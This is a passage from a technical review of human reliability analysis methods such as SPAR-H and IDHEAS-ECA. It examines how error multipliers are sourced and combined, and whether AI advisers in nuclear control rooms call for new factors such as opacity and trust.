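Double counting inflates the error probability more under the plain product than under the additive rule. Suppose the crew is stressed only because of the poor interface. Whaley and colleagues advise rating only the main cause, unless the two conditions affect performance separately. Dropping stress halves the plain product, from 0.40 to 0.20, but lowers the additive result only from 0.12 to 0.11. The additive result changes little here because the multiplier for stress is small compared with the one for the interface.

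### The same diagnosis with a factor for AI advice

We can now add a factor for the AI adviser with a multiplier of 5. It might represent advice that the crew can't easily check. Both the factor and the number are invented.

| Rule | Without the AI factor | With the AI factor | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product | 0.40 | 2.0 (impossible as a probability) | 5 times |
| Corrected SPAR-H rule | 0.29 | 0.67 | About 2.3 times |
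| Additive rule | 0.12 | 0.16 | About 1.3 times |

If an analyst corrects only results above 1, the estimate would rise from 0.40 to 0.67, a factor of about 1.7. An analyst therefore needs a rule for combining factors to know how far a statement such as "poor AI advice multiplies error by five" should raise an estimate.

The three rules give nearly the same result when every other factor is nominal. The AI factor then raises the error probability from 0.01 to 0.05 under the plain product and the additive rule, and to 0.048 under the corrected rule. The results differ more when the crew already has other problems.

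The two rules assume different things about how people behave. Under the additive rule, the AI factor adds 0.04 to the error probability whether the crew is calm and well equipped or stressed and short of information. Under the plain product, it raises the probability more for a crew that is already struggling. Multiplying is somewhat plausible when AI advice is combined with poor displays, because the crew then has less to check the advice against. That reason doesn't justify multiplying the AI factor by stress or by everything else on the list.

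The rules also give different amounts of credit for a helpful adviser. With a multiplier of 0.5, the plain product falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and the corrected result from 0.29 to 0.17. The additive result would fall only from 0.12 to 0.115. IDHEAS-ECA would not use a weight of 0.5, but an analyst could instead give credit by removing a bad condition. If the adviser gave the crew the reading they couldn't see, and this fully made up for the poor interface, the additive result would fall to 0.03.

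In IDHEAS-ECA, the result also depends on whether the analyst counts a harmful effect as a modifier or as part of the base probability. The table treats the AI factor as one more modifier. An analyst might instead treat bad advice as unreliable information, which belongs in the base probability and is therefore multiplied by all the modifiers. Suppose the advice contributes a base probability of 0.04, which alone has about the same effect as a multiplier of 5. The base rises from 0.01 to about 0.05, and the other conditions multiply this by 12, giving about 0.60 instead of 0.16. Baweja and colleagues found no comparable split between base factors and modifiers in the other methods they reviewed, and they recommend collecting more data to justify it.

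## Where the multipliers come from and how well they are supported

The SPAR-H manual doesn't clearly explain where its multipliers came from. Two years after the manual was published, *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traced them to THERP, other methods or expert judgement. Most come from THERP, though the match is often loose.

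### Tracing the SPAR-H numbers

The starting values have the clearest sources. The nominal 0.01 for diagnosis is THERP's median estimate of the probability that a control-room crew fails to diagnose an abnormal event within 30 minutes. The nominal 0.001 for action comes from the 1975 federal reactor study, which used it for operating a switch by mistake. THERP gives the same value for several similar slips, such as misreading a digital display.

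The table gives the sources of the multipliers that make a diagnosis error more likely.

| Factor | Multipliers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 10 | THERP estimates for diagnosis within 20 minutes (0.1) and 30 minutes (0.01) |
| Stress | 2; 5 | THERP multipliers for skilled staff |
| Complexity | 2; 5 | THERP estimates for responding to four and six alarms at once |
| Experience and training | 10 | Expert judgement; the closest THERP multiplier is 2 |
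| Procedures | 5; 20; 50 | THERP values that would give 3, 10 and 50 |
| Ergonomics and interface | 10; 50 | THERP values for unclear labels and for badly designed controls |
| Fitness for duty | 5 | Expert judgement, slightly above the HEART value |
| Work processes | 2 | HEART, adjusted by expert judgement |

THERP doesn't clearly separate diagnosis from action, so a THERP value usually matched only one of the two. The developers generally used the same multiplier for the other. For example, the complexity multipliers come from estimates of how often operators fail to respond to alarms. Boring and Blackman match these estimates to action, but analysts use the multipliers for diagnosis too.

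The interface multiplier of 50 is probably the most important for AI advice, because an analyst might treat a wrong recommendation as misleading information. THERP has no value for missing or misleading displays, so the developers used one of its worst values for interface problems, an error probability of 0.05 for a manual control that works against what most people expect. This is 50 times the nominal probability of an action error. They also used 50 for diagnosis, so the multiplier for being misled about the state of the plant is based on the probability of moving a control the wrong way.

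The choice of baseline can change a multiplier tenfold. In the 1995 version of the method, the developers matched a THERP value of 0.05 to diagnosis with poor procedures. That value is five times the diagnosis baseline of 0.01, so the multiplier was 5. In the current version, they match the same value to an action with no procedure. It is 50 times the action baseline of 0.001, so the multiplier is 50.

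THERP had no ready way to credit good conditions, so the developers mostly used expert judgement to set multipliers below 1. Boring and Blackman call these multipliers cautious and say they have a negligible effect. That description is hard to reconcile with a multiplier of 0.1 for an obvious diagnosis.

A close match to THERP doesn't show that a multiplier rests on data. Takao and colleagues note that the origin of the data behind THERP's own multipliers is unclear, and Swain himself hoped that someone would strengthen his tables. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the method can't guarantee valid estimates, and that the factors may not be independent or combine by multiplication.

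### Weights from published error rates

According to *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data* (Xing and Chang, 2018), the NRC wanted a stronger basis for its newer methods because there were about fifty HRA methods, and estimates varied both between methods and between analysts. Xing and Chang thought the lack of good data added to the variation.

Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, describe the collection of error data that NRC staff built for this purpose. It has 27 tables, including one for each of the 20 factors in IDHEAS-ECA. The staff took data from nuclear plants and simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and panels of experts. For each result, they recorded the type of failure, the conditions and the error rate.

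One experiment shows how to derive a weight from such data. Altmann and colleagues interrupted people who were carrying out a memorised sequence of steps on a computer. People lost their place in 2% of cases without an interruption, 4% after a 3-second interruption, 10% after a 13-second one and 14% after a 22-second one. Dividing the three interruption rates by the 2% baseline gives weights of 2, 5 and 7. The rate at which people chose the correct step but carried it out wrongly stayed at 2% with or without interruptions. The right weight for "interruption" therefore depends on how long it lasts and which error the analyst is worried about.

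Few studies isolate one condition and one type of failure this cleanly. If a reported error rate covered both understanding a situation and deciding what to do, the staff split it equally between the two unless the source gave a reason not to. They made first estimates from the clean results, used them to separate the mixed results, and repeated the process. They did this by hand in 2019 because there were too few data and too many unknowns for a stable statistical fit. They also adjusted some values to agree with an earlier panel's expert judgement.

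For some attributes of work processes and teamwork, the staff had no usable error rates. They set the weight at 1.2 if studies showed harm to another measure of performance that the staff couldn't convert into errors, and at 1.1 if the only evidence came from ratings, observations or investigations of past events. These low weights mean that nobody has measured the attribute's effect on error rates, so they aren't evidence that the attribute hardly matters.

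Other numbers rest on counts of real work. Preischl and Hellmich used records from German nuclear plants to estimate how often staff did certain tasks and how often they made errors in them. Staff chose the wrong control 7 times in 8,058 operations and skipped steps in 3 of 3,067 task sequences. Both rates are close to SPAR-H's nominal 0.001 for action. The true rates may be higher, because people correct some errors without reporting them. Still, this is better evidence than most of the SPAR-H multipliers have.

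According to the draft, nobody has independently verified the data points, and Xing and colleagues advise practitioners to check them before using them. The draft's advantage over the SPAR-H numbers is that an analyst can look up the experiment behind a weight and decide whether its conditions resemble those in a control room.

### Multiplying or adding

Most methods multiply the factors together. Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight developers and researchers about this for a review that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory carried out for the NRC. The interviewees generally had no strong mathematical reason for multiplying, and mostly described it as a convention inherited from THERP. One called it simple and intuitive, and others liked that it gives higher, and so more cautious, estimates than addition.

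Experiments mostly suggest the opposite. Baweja and colleagues reviewed research on combinations of factors, such as heat and noise, or ability and conscientiousness. The results were somewhat mixed, but two factors together very rarely did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. However, many of the studies covered only one or two factors and were not designed to find a general rule.

The interviewees also disagreed about the evidence. The interviewee on HEART knew of no consistent case where factors did more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, and knew of some where one factor offset another, such as noise keeping sleep-deprived people alert. The interviewee on NARA had seen data in which several factors together had a greater effect than that sum.

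A study of drivers by Patten and colleagues, which Xing and colleagues include in their draft, lets us compare the two rules. Experienced drivers made errors at a rate of 0.12 on a simple task and 0.25 on a complex one. For inexperienced drivers, the rate on the simple task was 0.21. Inexperience alone therefore multiplied errors by 1.75, and complexity alone by about 2.1. These are the predictions for inexperienced drivers on the complex task:

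- Multiplying: 0.12 × 1.75 × 2.08 = 0.44
- Adding: 0.12 + 0.09 + 0.13 = 0.34
- Observed: 0.32

Adding is much closer than the plain product. But the corrected SPAR-H rule gives 0.33 with the same two multipliers, so we can't tell from this study whether that rule or adding fits better. The error rates were also far higher than the 0.01 or 0.001 that analysts usually start from, and a high rate has less room to rise.

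Neither rule works for another experiment in the same collection, in which pilots read instrument dials under different levels of light and acceleration. In the brightest light, they misread 7% of the dials at both 2G and 4G (two and four times normal gravity). With a thousandth of the light, they misread 20% at 2G and 45% at 4G. The higher acceleration caused no measurable increase in errors in bright light, so adding and multiplying both predict 20% for the dimmer light at 4G.

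IDHEAS-ECA adds the effects of factors because adding fitted the studies Xing and colleagues reviewed better than multiplying did, though they accept that no single rule may fit every combination. Adding seems a reasonable default, but the dial readings show how it could fail for an AI adviser. Advice that is hard to check might do little harm while the crew has good instruments and plenty of time, but a great deal when they have neither. An experiment that varied only the advice would not detect this interaction.

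Baweja and colleagues recommend experiments that each vary three factors, as one of the interviewees suggested. With two levels per factor, each experiment would test eight combinations. This would show whether pairs of factors interact and whether a third changes the result. The experiments would need a lot of data, because at a basic error rate of 0.01, 1,000 attempts under good conditions would produce only about ten errors. Researchers would probably have to use harder tasks and then argue that the pattern carries over to easier ones.

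### When factors occur together

All but one of the interviewees believed that the factors depend on one another, although most methods treat them as independent. Baweja and colleagues suggest that adding is appropriate if the factors are independent, while multiplying may be appropriate if they are not. This conflates whether two conditions tend to occur together, as stress and a shortage of time do, with whether one makes the other more harmful, as dim light did for acceleration. Two conditions can often occur together without either making the other more harmful.

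Analysts who take multipliers from real events can double-count the effects of conditions that occur together. Suppose diagnosis errors are five times as common in complex events as in simple ones. Complex events also tend to be stressful, so stress causes part of the increase. An analyst who gives complexity a multiplier of 5 and then applies another multiplier for stress counts part of the effect of stress twice.

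Takao and colleagues calculated how large the mistake could be, using a correlation of 0.588 between stress and complexity from reports of events at Korean plants. If errors rise fivefold when complexity is high, they attribute a factor of 2.59 to complexity itself and the remaining factor of 1.93 to the stress that usually comes with it. The same correction also reduces a stress multiplier of 5 to 2.59. When stress and complexity are both at their worst level, the combined multiplier therefore falls from 25 to about 6.7.

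The exact figures depend on strong assumptions, including that the multipliers follow a normal distribution and that both factors vary equally. Takao and colleagues also assume that the SPAR-H multipliers came from data in which stress and complexity occurred together. But Boring and Blackman trace the multipliers to separate THERP tables, one for stress and one for alarms, and it isn't clear how much stress the alarm estimates already include.

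The method's history gives another reason to worry about this pair. In 1995, complexity, stress and workload were a single factor with a maximum multiplier of 5, except when the crew had too little time. When the developers split it up in 1999, stress and complexity each kept a maximum of 5. The multiplier for a very complex and very stressful diagnosis could therefore rise from 5 to 25, although nobody had found that such diagnoses were five times as error-prone as previously thought.

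The correlation came from Park, Jung and Kim (2019), in *Inter-relationships between performance shaping factors for human reliability analysis*, who studied both reports of unexpected reactor shutdowns in Korea and a simulator experiment with a digital control room. Correlations in the Korean reports might hold more widely if they also appear in Boring's US incident reports. Available time and stress had a correlation of 0.65 in Korea, and they are in the same cluster in Boring's results. People feel stressed when they are short of time, which would explain the link. Training and procedures had almost the same correlation in Korea, but they are in different clusters in Boring's results, so that link may not hold elsewhere.

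Park and colleagues point out that event reports and simulators can show different things. Reports cover only events where something went wrong, so they may help identify combinations of conditions that lead to errors. Simulator records also include occasions when the crew did well under the same conditions. An analyst correcting multipliers would want both kinds of data.

Correlation also doesn't show which condition causes the other. In *Analysis of Causal Relationships in Performance Shaping Factors*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to address this for digital control rooms. They identified ten main factors, then built a causal model of human reliability using correlation analysis and DEMATEL, a technique for working out which factors drive others, usually from expert ratings. An analyst can use such a model to notice that two ratings may have the same cause. Using it to correct an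 error probability is harder, because the analyst also needs to know how much harm each condition does when the other is absent.

### Predictions and simulator crews

Even if individual multipliers have weak support, the method as a whole might still predict errors well. Researchers have tested this by asking analysts to predict how crews would perform in a simulator, then comparing the predictions with what the crews did.

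Xing and colleagues describe one of the worst misses from the international benchmark study. The steam generators had lost their water supply, and the crews had to start "bleed and feed" cooling before the generators boiled dry. This means releasing hot coolant from the reactor while pumping in cold water. The procedure required them to start when the water levels fell below 12%, but two of the three level indicators had failed and stayed above that mark. The crews were also busy with a faulty pump, because it seemed to offer a way to restore the normal water supply.

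Seven of the ten crews failed to start the cooling in time. Fourteen teams of analysts had received the scenario and the procedures in advance, and most predicted a much lower probability of failure. Chance can't explain a gap this large. If the true probability had been 0.1, seven or more failures among ten crews would happen about once in 110,000 such tests.

Most of the analyst teams hadn't recognised that the failed indicators would hide the problem, so better multipliers would not have helped them much. On the SPAR-H worksheets, an analyst who noticed this and rated the interface as misleading would start from 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, which is not far from the observed 0.7, while one who missed it and rated everything nominal would stay at 0.01. Despite its odd origins, the multiplier of 50 gives a sensible answer here if the analyst thinks to use it, but one task is very little evidence for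 the number.

The harder tube rupture described earlier, where seven of fourteen crews failed, also involved indications that were faulty without the crews knowing. These two cases suggest that analysts should look especially for situations where the evidence seems normal but is wrong.

The US benchmark study was much smaller, with four crews from one plant running three scenarios. In one scenario, the reactor coolant pumps lost both their cooling water and the water that protects their seals. The crews hadn't trained for this rare double loss. They had to stop the coolant pumps and start another pump. All four crews stopped the coolant pumps between 7.6 and 11.5 minutes into the scenario, but Xing and colleagues don't list a time when any crew started the other pump.

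Results like this can show which tasks are difficult and how much crews vary in speed. But the error probabilities in a PRA are often 0.01 or lower, and a sample of four crews is even less adequate for checking such low values than the fourteen in the tube rupture study. The benchmarks are therefore most informative about tasks that many crews fail.

### What this means for a new factor

A rough multiplier alone would not be a fair reason to reject a factor for AI advice. The multiplier analysts already use for misleading displays came from manual controls, and the one for low training is five times the closest THERP value. One good experiment comparing crews' error rates with and without bad advice would give an AI factor better support than several established factors have.

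The same weaknesses are a reason to be careful about adding factors. The eight SPAR-H factors form 28 pairs, and a ninth would add eight more that might overlap or interact. Bad AI advice seems likely to coincide with unusual plant conditions, unreliable readings and complex diagnoses, all of which can already raise the estimate. If an analyst multiplies the estimate by another 5 for the AI, the existing factors may already account for some of that increase, and there is currently no reliable way to work out how much.

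The benchmark failure suggests that an AI factor could be useful even with a poor multiplier. Most of the analyst teams underestimated the risk because they didn't notice that the indicators would mislead the crew. A factor that made analysts ask what the crew would see if the AI adviser were wrong might prevent a similar mistake. Analysts could also ask that question without a new factor if the method's guidance included it.

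## The view that existing factors already cover AI advisers

Some specialists think that analysts can assess an AI adviser with the factors they already have. The case for this has four steps:

1. A performance-shaping factor describes the circumstances of the person doing the task, whatever technology produces those circumstances.
2. An AI adviser affects that person through the interface, the complexity of the task, training, procedures and teamwork.
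3. The standard methods already have factors for all of these.
4. A separate factor for AI would therefore count the same influence twice.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. An analyst could agree that every effect of AI advice fits somewhere on the existing lists and still want a new factor, either because the old ones give the wrong numbers or because analysts forget to use them.

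### Factors that do not depend on the technology

Xing and colleagues, who developed IDHEAS-ECA, describe the method as "cognition centered, technology neutral" and intend it for both analogue and digital control rooms. It starts from the mental and practical steps of a task. A crew has to carry these out whether its information comes from a dial, a touchscreen or an AI adviser, so the analyst can ask the same questions about what might go wrong. In their draft on error data, Xing and colleagues say that this focus on the human lets analysts extend the methods to novel situations.

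In *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization*, Xing and Chang took features of digital instrumentation and control, such as scrolling alarm lists, worked out how staff could fail when using them, and looked for attributes in IDHEAS-ECA that describe the problem. For scrolling lists, they found two attributes, one for related information that staff can't see all at once and one for alarms that don't stand out from a crowded background.

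They also analysed two cases adapted from real events, in which staff maintained or operated digital systems. People who use on-screen controls lose the feedback of seeing and touching a physical switch, and their colleagues can't check their work as well. The system also responds so fast that there is less chance to catch a mistake. IDHEAS-ECA has attributes that describe such problems.

This is reasonable evidence that the list can describe digital equipment, but it doesn't test the estimates. Both cases involved simple actions and no difficult diagnosis, and Xing and Chang couldn't rate many of the factors because they had left out the specific context of the events. They describe validation as a continuing process.

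Xing and Chang also note that digital equipment may affect different attributes of a factor than analogue equipment does. A defender of the existing factors could say the same about AI. If an adviser causes a problem that no attribute describes, a method's developers could add an attribute under "interface" or "training" without changing the list of factors.

### Bye's comparison with automation

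In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), Andreas Bye of the Institute for Energy Technology in Norway applies similar reasoning to AI. He accepts that digital controls and automation can create new failure modes that analysts have to include. He then asks whether AI would add any beyond those of automation, and answers "Maybe not", because the human's role in relation to the technology matters, not how engineers implement it. Most modern HRA methods start from the human, so he thinks analysts can still use them.

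Bye discusses using AI to filter alarms during a disturbance. The crew reads the shortened list and decides what to do. If the filter hides an important alarm, the crew may miss the fault, whether the filter runs on an engineer's rules or on a neural network. The human failure event is the same in both cases, and the analyst would describe it in the same words.

The argument is persuasive, but it covers less than the four-step case needs. Bye compares AI with automation, so his conclusion depends on how well existing methods treat automation. It also concerns failure modes, the ways people can fail, rather than how likely each failure is. Two alarm filters could lead to the same kind of failure, but one could do so ten times as often as the other.

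Bye thinks implementation matters for other purposes. Engineers can to some extent validate that a machine-learning program gives the same output for the same input, and can then treat it much like ordinary software. Large language models can hallucinate, so he would not trust them completely and expects regulators to treat them differently. He notes that AI engineers may be satisfied with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million.

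This difference could affect crew training. If a program fails in the same way every time, instructors can reproduce the failure in a simulator and teach operators to recognise it. That is much harder when the failures are irregular. A defender of the existing factors could reply that the analyst should then give a worse rating to the existing training factor. The reply is fair, but it depends on analysts knowing enough about the adviser to change the rating.

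Bye also lists misplaced trust among the problems of human-AI teams. An operator can trust a system that gives wrong answers, or distrust one that is always right. Researchers have studied this in automation for many years. That supports his view that the problem isn't new, but it doesn't show which factor an analyst should rate.

### Where an analyst could put the adviser

Skogstad and colleagues suggest several existing factors that could cover an AI adviser. The most obvious is the interface, because the SPAR-H manual includes the adequacy of computer software in its interface factor, and Petro-HRA does much the same. An analyst could also treat the adviser as part of the task's complexity, or consider under experience and training whether the operators know how to work with it. Skogstad and colleagues say that if people come to regard the AI as more like a person than software, it could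 go under teamwork, which is a separate factor in Petro-HRA. In 2024, they thought this last option sounded like science fiction.

The estimate depends on which factor the analyst chooses. If the analyst rates the interface as poor because of a troublesome adviser, the SPAR-H estimate for a diagnosis error rises from 0.01 to 0.1. If the analyst instead rates the diagnosis as moderately complex, the estimate rises to 0.02. Doing both gives 0.2, which may count a single problem twice.

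Some of these factors fit an AI adviser badly. SPAR-H counts experience in months, so an operator with ten years in the control room but two weeks with the adviser could still get a nominal rating. The complexity rating is also a problem, because an adviser that names the fault can make the diagnosis look easy. An analyst who applied SPAR-H's credit for an obvious diagnosis would reduce the estimated error probability to 0.001, and that credit would be wrong when the adviser named the wrong fault.

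Skogstad and colleagues don't present their mapping as a full solution. They point out that nobody set the values in the methods with AI in mind. If the field continues to use static HRA, which analyses a fixed task under fixed conditions, they think it should ideally have new task types and factors designed for AI. So they support the claim that analysts can fit an AI adviser into the existing methods today, but they don't suggest that a new factor would be redundant.

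They also raise a problem that would affect old and new factors equally. An AI system may need to keep learning to reach its full capabilities, and each change can make the analysis outdated. A plant could avoid this by freezing the adviser and repeating the analysis after each update, but it would lose some of the benefit of continued learning.

### The transparency factor in IDHEAS-ECA

IDHEAS-ECA already has a factor for the transparency of the plant's systems and controls, which Xing and colleagues also apply when staff are unclear about how systems depend on one another. This makes IDHEAS-ECA the strongest counterexample to the claim, common among people who want new factors, that the old lists omit opacity. An adviser is opaque when the user can't see what it is doing, what it relies on or when it is failing.

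The factor has four attributes, with a separate weight for each type of failure.

| Attribute | Detection | Understanding | Decision-making | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System departs from its intended behaviour in unusual conditions | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| System does not reset as intended | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 10 |
| System is too complex or opaque for staff to predict its behaviour | None | 2 | None | None |
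| Staff cannot see how the system might fail | None | 2 | None | None |

The weights of 1.1 are placeholders, and the others come from the NRC's collection of error data. None of the weights applies to coordination between teams.

The table already covers much of what people mean by opacity. The third attribute covers an adviser whose output the crew can't predict, and the fourth covers one whose weaknesses they don't know. Nothing in the table clearly covers what the adviser relies on, such as which sensors it used for a particular diagnosis. Knowing an adviser's weaknesses also doesn't ensure that the crew can tell when it is failing. They might know that it sometimes confuses a tube rupture with a broken steam line, but not whether it has done so today.

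Bye, citing work by Skraaning and Jamieson on automation, says designers can try to let users see into a system, by explaining its internal workings, or see through it, by explaining its function and use. He regards AI as a black box, so he doesn't expect the first from it, but he thinks an adviser might manage the second by giving the reasons for its conclusions. The IDHEAS-ECA attributes don't separate the two, so an analyst could count an adviser that has unintelligible workings but gives excellent reasons as either opaque or transparent, depending on how they read "complex or nontransparent".

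The other limit is that IDHEAS-ECA's estimate of how much an unpredictable adviser raises the probability of error comes from other kinds of system. When the three base factors are all favourable, the method sets the probability of failing to understand the situation at 0.001. An unpredictable adviser doubles this to 0.002, and one that also has hidden failure modes raises it to 0.003. Experiments on transparency could show whether the doubling is about right for AI.

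Failure to check misleading evidence is a central worry about AI advice, and IDHEAS-ECA gives it much larger weights than transparency. It may therefore be a better argument for the existing list. The table shows how some of these attributes, each applied alone, would change the same base probability of 0.001.

| Factor | Attribute | Probability of failing to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Staff cannot predict the system's behaviour | 0.002 |
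| Training | Staff have not learned to seek confirmation before dismissing critical data | 0.010 |
| Training | Staff stop gathering data too early because they know too little about how systems fail | 0.015 |
| Procedures | No guidance to seek confirmation when data may mislead | 0.030 |
| Information | Key information is misleading or inaccurate | 0.30 |

It is reasonable that these different conditions have different effects. A crew with an opaque adviser is in a better position if it has a firm rule to check the advice against the instruments, and IDHEAS-ECA can represent that difference. But nobody wrote its attributes for AI advice, so two analysts assessing the same adviser could choose different rows and get estimates that differ by a factor of 150.

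### The assumption that training makes systems transparent

A factor for opacity helps only if analysts use it. The IDHEAS-ECA worksheet includes ready-made wording for actions in the main control room. For transparency, the suggested wording is "no impact", on the grounds that the systems "should be transparent to the operators due to their training".

This is a sensible starting point for conventional equipment. Engineers designed the logic of a reactor's protection system and can write it down, instructors can teach it, and a simulator can reproduce it. Operators also spend years working with the same equipment.

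The assumption is much weaker for an AI adviser. Instructors can teach a crew what the adviser is for, how to use it and which mistakes it made during testing, but they can't teach a decision process that its developers can't describe. Skogstad and colleagues note that it is hard to understand how systems with millions or billions of parameters reach decisions, or to predict their behaviour reliably. If the adviser keeps learning after the course, even good training will go out of date.

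An analyst could still defend the "no impact" rating for some advisers. Suppose the plant has frozen the program, restricted it to a few well-tested faults, and given crews plenty of simulator practice in which it is sometimes wrong. If the crews can usually predict where it will fail, they understand it well enough for the purpose, however it works internally. The analyst would need simulator evidence that they can, because a training certificate alone wouldn't show it.

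The worksheet has similar wording for most of the other factors that might cover the adviser. It suggests "no impact" for the interface because the control room meets regulatory requirements, for procedures because operators follow the emergency procedures, for training because the operators have licences, and for teamwork because the analyst assumes it is adequate. An analyst who accepted all of these could account for the AI adviser only through the three base factors.

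The wording is optional, and Xing and colleagues warn that analysts who skip the systematic study of the scenario can underestimate the risk. A careful analyst would therefore notice a new adviser. But the third step of the argument is only that the factors exist, and the worksheet makes it easy to leave them all at their defaults.

### Rating one opaque adviser with two methods

Suppose a crew has to find out which steam generator is leaking. In large, clear text next to the relevant alarms, the AI adviser states that a tube has ruptured in generator B and that the crew should isolate that generator. The adviser doesn't show which readings it used, how confident it is, or whether it has seen a case like this before. All other conditions are rated nominal in SPAR-H and no impact in IDHEAS-ECA.

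| How the analyst treats the opacity | SPAR-H interface rating | Diagnosis error | IDHEAS-ECA transparency rating | Failure to understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Good (0.5) | 0.005 | No impact | 0.001 |
| Gives it some weight | Nominal (1) | 0.01 | Unpredictable behaviour (2) | 0.002 |
| Gives it full weight | Poor (10) | 0.10 | Unpredictable behaviour and hidden failure modes (2 and 2) | 0.003 |

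The analyst's view of the opacity changes the estimate by a factor of 20 in SPAR-H and by a factor of three in IDHEAS-ECA. Because the two methods define their failures differently, comparing these factors is more useful than comparing the estimates themselves.

SPAR-H captures the quality of the display and allows a heavy penalty for bad software. But it gives the interface only one level, so an analyst can't record that this adviser is easy to read but hard to understand. An analyst who lets the good and bad qualities cancel out would choose "nominal", and the adviser would then have no effect on the estimate. Whaley and colleagues advise departing from nominal only where a condition drives performance. Following that advice could lead to the same result, because the adviser's opacity does little visible harm while its advice is right.

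IDHEAS-ECA handles this better. The analyst can rate the interface "no impact" because the layout is good and still record the opacity under transparency. However, the two relevant attributes affect only understanding. If the crew stops watching the radiation readings because the adviser is monitoring them, that is a failure of detection, and the weights don't change its probability. They also don't change the probability of a decision-making failure, such as when the crew correctly identifies the leak but follows a bad recommendation about what to do next.

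Now suppose the adviser is wrong and generator A is leaking. In SPAR-H, the analyst could rate the interface as misleading, which gives 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. This level replaces "poor", so the estimate is the same whether or not the wrong adviser shows its reasoning. In IDHEAS-ECA, misleading key information gives a base probability of 0.3, and the two transparency attributes raise it to 0.9. IDHEAS-ECA can therefore represent opacity as a small problem when the advice is right and a large one when it is wrong, which seems realistic.

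Both calculations treat the adviser's message as an instrument reading. That may be too pessimistic if the real instruments are working and the crew looks at them. It also leaves the analyst to decide whether the advice in the scenario is right, and neither method's interface or transparency factor helps with that.

### When a new factor would double count

Suppose SPAR-H's developers added a factor for opacity with an invented multiplier of 5. An analyst who had already rated the interface as poor because the adviser gives no reasons would count the same problem twice and get an error probability of 0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5. The interface rating alone would give 0.1, and the opacity factor alone would give 0.05. Defenders of the existing factors are concerned about this double counting, which is easy to do because SPAR-H's definition of the interface includes software.

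But an analyst who had rated the same interface as good because of its layout would get 0.01 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.025, counting the opacity only once. The new factor double-counts opacity only if the analyst has already included it in the old ratings, which overlapping definitions make likely but not inevitable.

Developers could also redraw the boundaries between factors, as Laumann and Rasmussen proposed for time pressure. They could add an opacity factor and tell analysts to rate only layout, legibility and controls under the interface factor. Analysts would have to learn the new boundary, and estimates from before and after the change would be harder to compare.

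Keeping the existing factors doesn't prevent double counting either. When an AI adviser is wrong and contradicts the instruments, two IDHEAS-ECA attributes could apply. One covers conflicts in key information and has a base probability of 0.05. The other, under task complexity, covers conflicting information or cues and has a base probability of 0.1. An analyst who selects both gets about 0.145 for what may be one conflict. The method's rule about skipping repeats doesn't apply, because it covers only the 17 factors that aren't base factors, and both attributes belong to base factors.

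The objection is therefore strong against adding a general opacity factor to IDHEAS-ECA, which already covers much of what that factor would. Developers might do better to add attributes and rewrite the worksheet's suggested wording. The objection is weaker against a factor for how closely the crew's reliance matches the adviser's accuracy, since neither SPAR-H nor IDHEAS-ECA has one.

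## The view that AI advisers need factors of their own

In *Human errors and influencing factors in digital control rooms*, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2024) argue that HRA considers trust only as part of teamwork, resources and organisational culture, not as trust in automation. The closest factor they found is "confidence in information", from the Phoenix method. It covers how far a team believes its information is accurate and credible. They point out that this confidence may depend heavily on how reliable and transparent the automation is.

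They write about automation in digital control rooms generally, not AI advisers in particular. One example is computerised procedures that can diagnose a fault and carry out steps. They want factor lists to include characteristics of the automation, mainly its level and transparency. They think both affect trust and situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

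### How automation could lead to error

Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh use a ten-point scale from 1978 for the level of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help, at level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 10 it ignores the human. An AI adviser that names one fault and recommends one response is at level 4.

At higher levels of automation, operators handle fewer situations themselves and spend more time watching. They can lose track of what the plant is doing, so they may fail to take over when the automation can't cope. Even if they do take over, they can misread the situation because they have only just returned to the controls.

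The operators' task also depends on how the takeover starts. If the automation detects that it can't handle the situation, it alerts the operators and they respond, which Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh call a passive takeover. If it fails without detecting the failure, the operators have to notice the danger and take over without an alert, which they call a proactive takeover. An analyst might record the same human failure in both cases, but the proactive takeover requires much more detection and diagnosis.

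An adviser has no control to hand back, but its failures can differ in a similar way. If it reports that it can't identify the fault, the crew know that they have to diagnose it themselves. If it confidently names the wrong steam generator, they have to realise without any prompt that they still need to diagnose the fault.

Transparency means giving operators the information they need to understand the automation and trust it to the right degree. For example, when unmanned aircraft changed their flight paths without notifying operators, the operators understood the aircraft less well and misused them. But Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh warn that a lot of transparency can distract operators, add to their workload or make them trust the automation too much. A rating for transparency would therefore have to describe which information helps, since more information could improve or worsen operators'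 performance.

Too little or too much trust in automation can cause problems. Drivers who distrust an automated car may brake too early or when they shouldn't, and may tire themselves out by watching it constantly. Drivers who trust it too much watch it less closely and react late.

In this account, poor transparency distorts trust, and distorted trust leads to a failed takeover. Rating both transparency and trust would therefore risk the same double counting as rating both a poor interface and the stress it causes. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh don't resolve this, and they also leave open how to measure trust and situation awareness, how much each changes the probability of a failed takeover, and how to fit them into existing lists of factors. They make a reasonable case that something is missing from those lists, but an analyst couldn't yet use what they propose.

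### Takeovers with and without a warning

Much of the thinking about takeovers comes from work on autonomous ships, which people on shore supervise and sometimes have to control. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, found that unsafe human control actions on these ships are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

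In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) tested takeovers in a simulator of a small passenger ferry in Trondheim, Norway. Half of the 32 participants were experienced navigators, and the other half regularly played computer games. The ferry could stop by itself to let one boat pass, but stopping put it in the path of another boat, which would hit it unless the participant took control.

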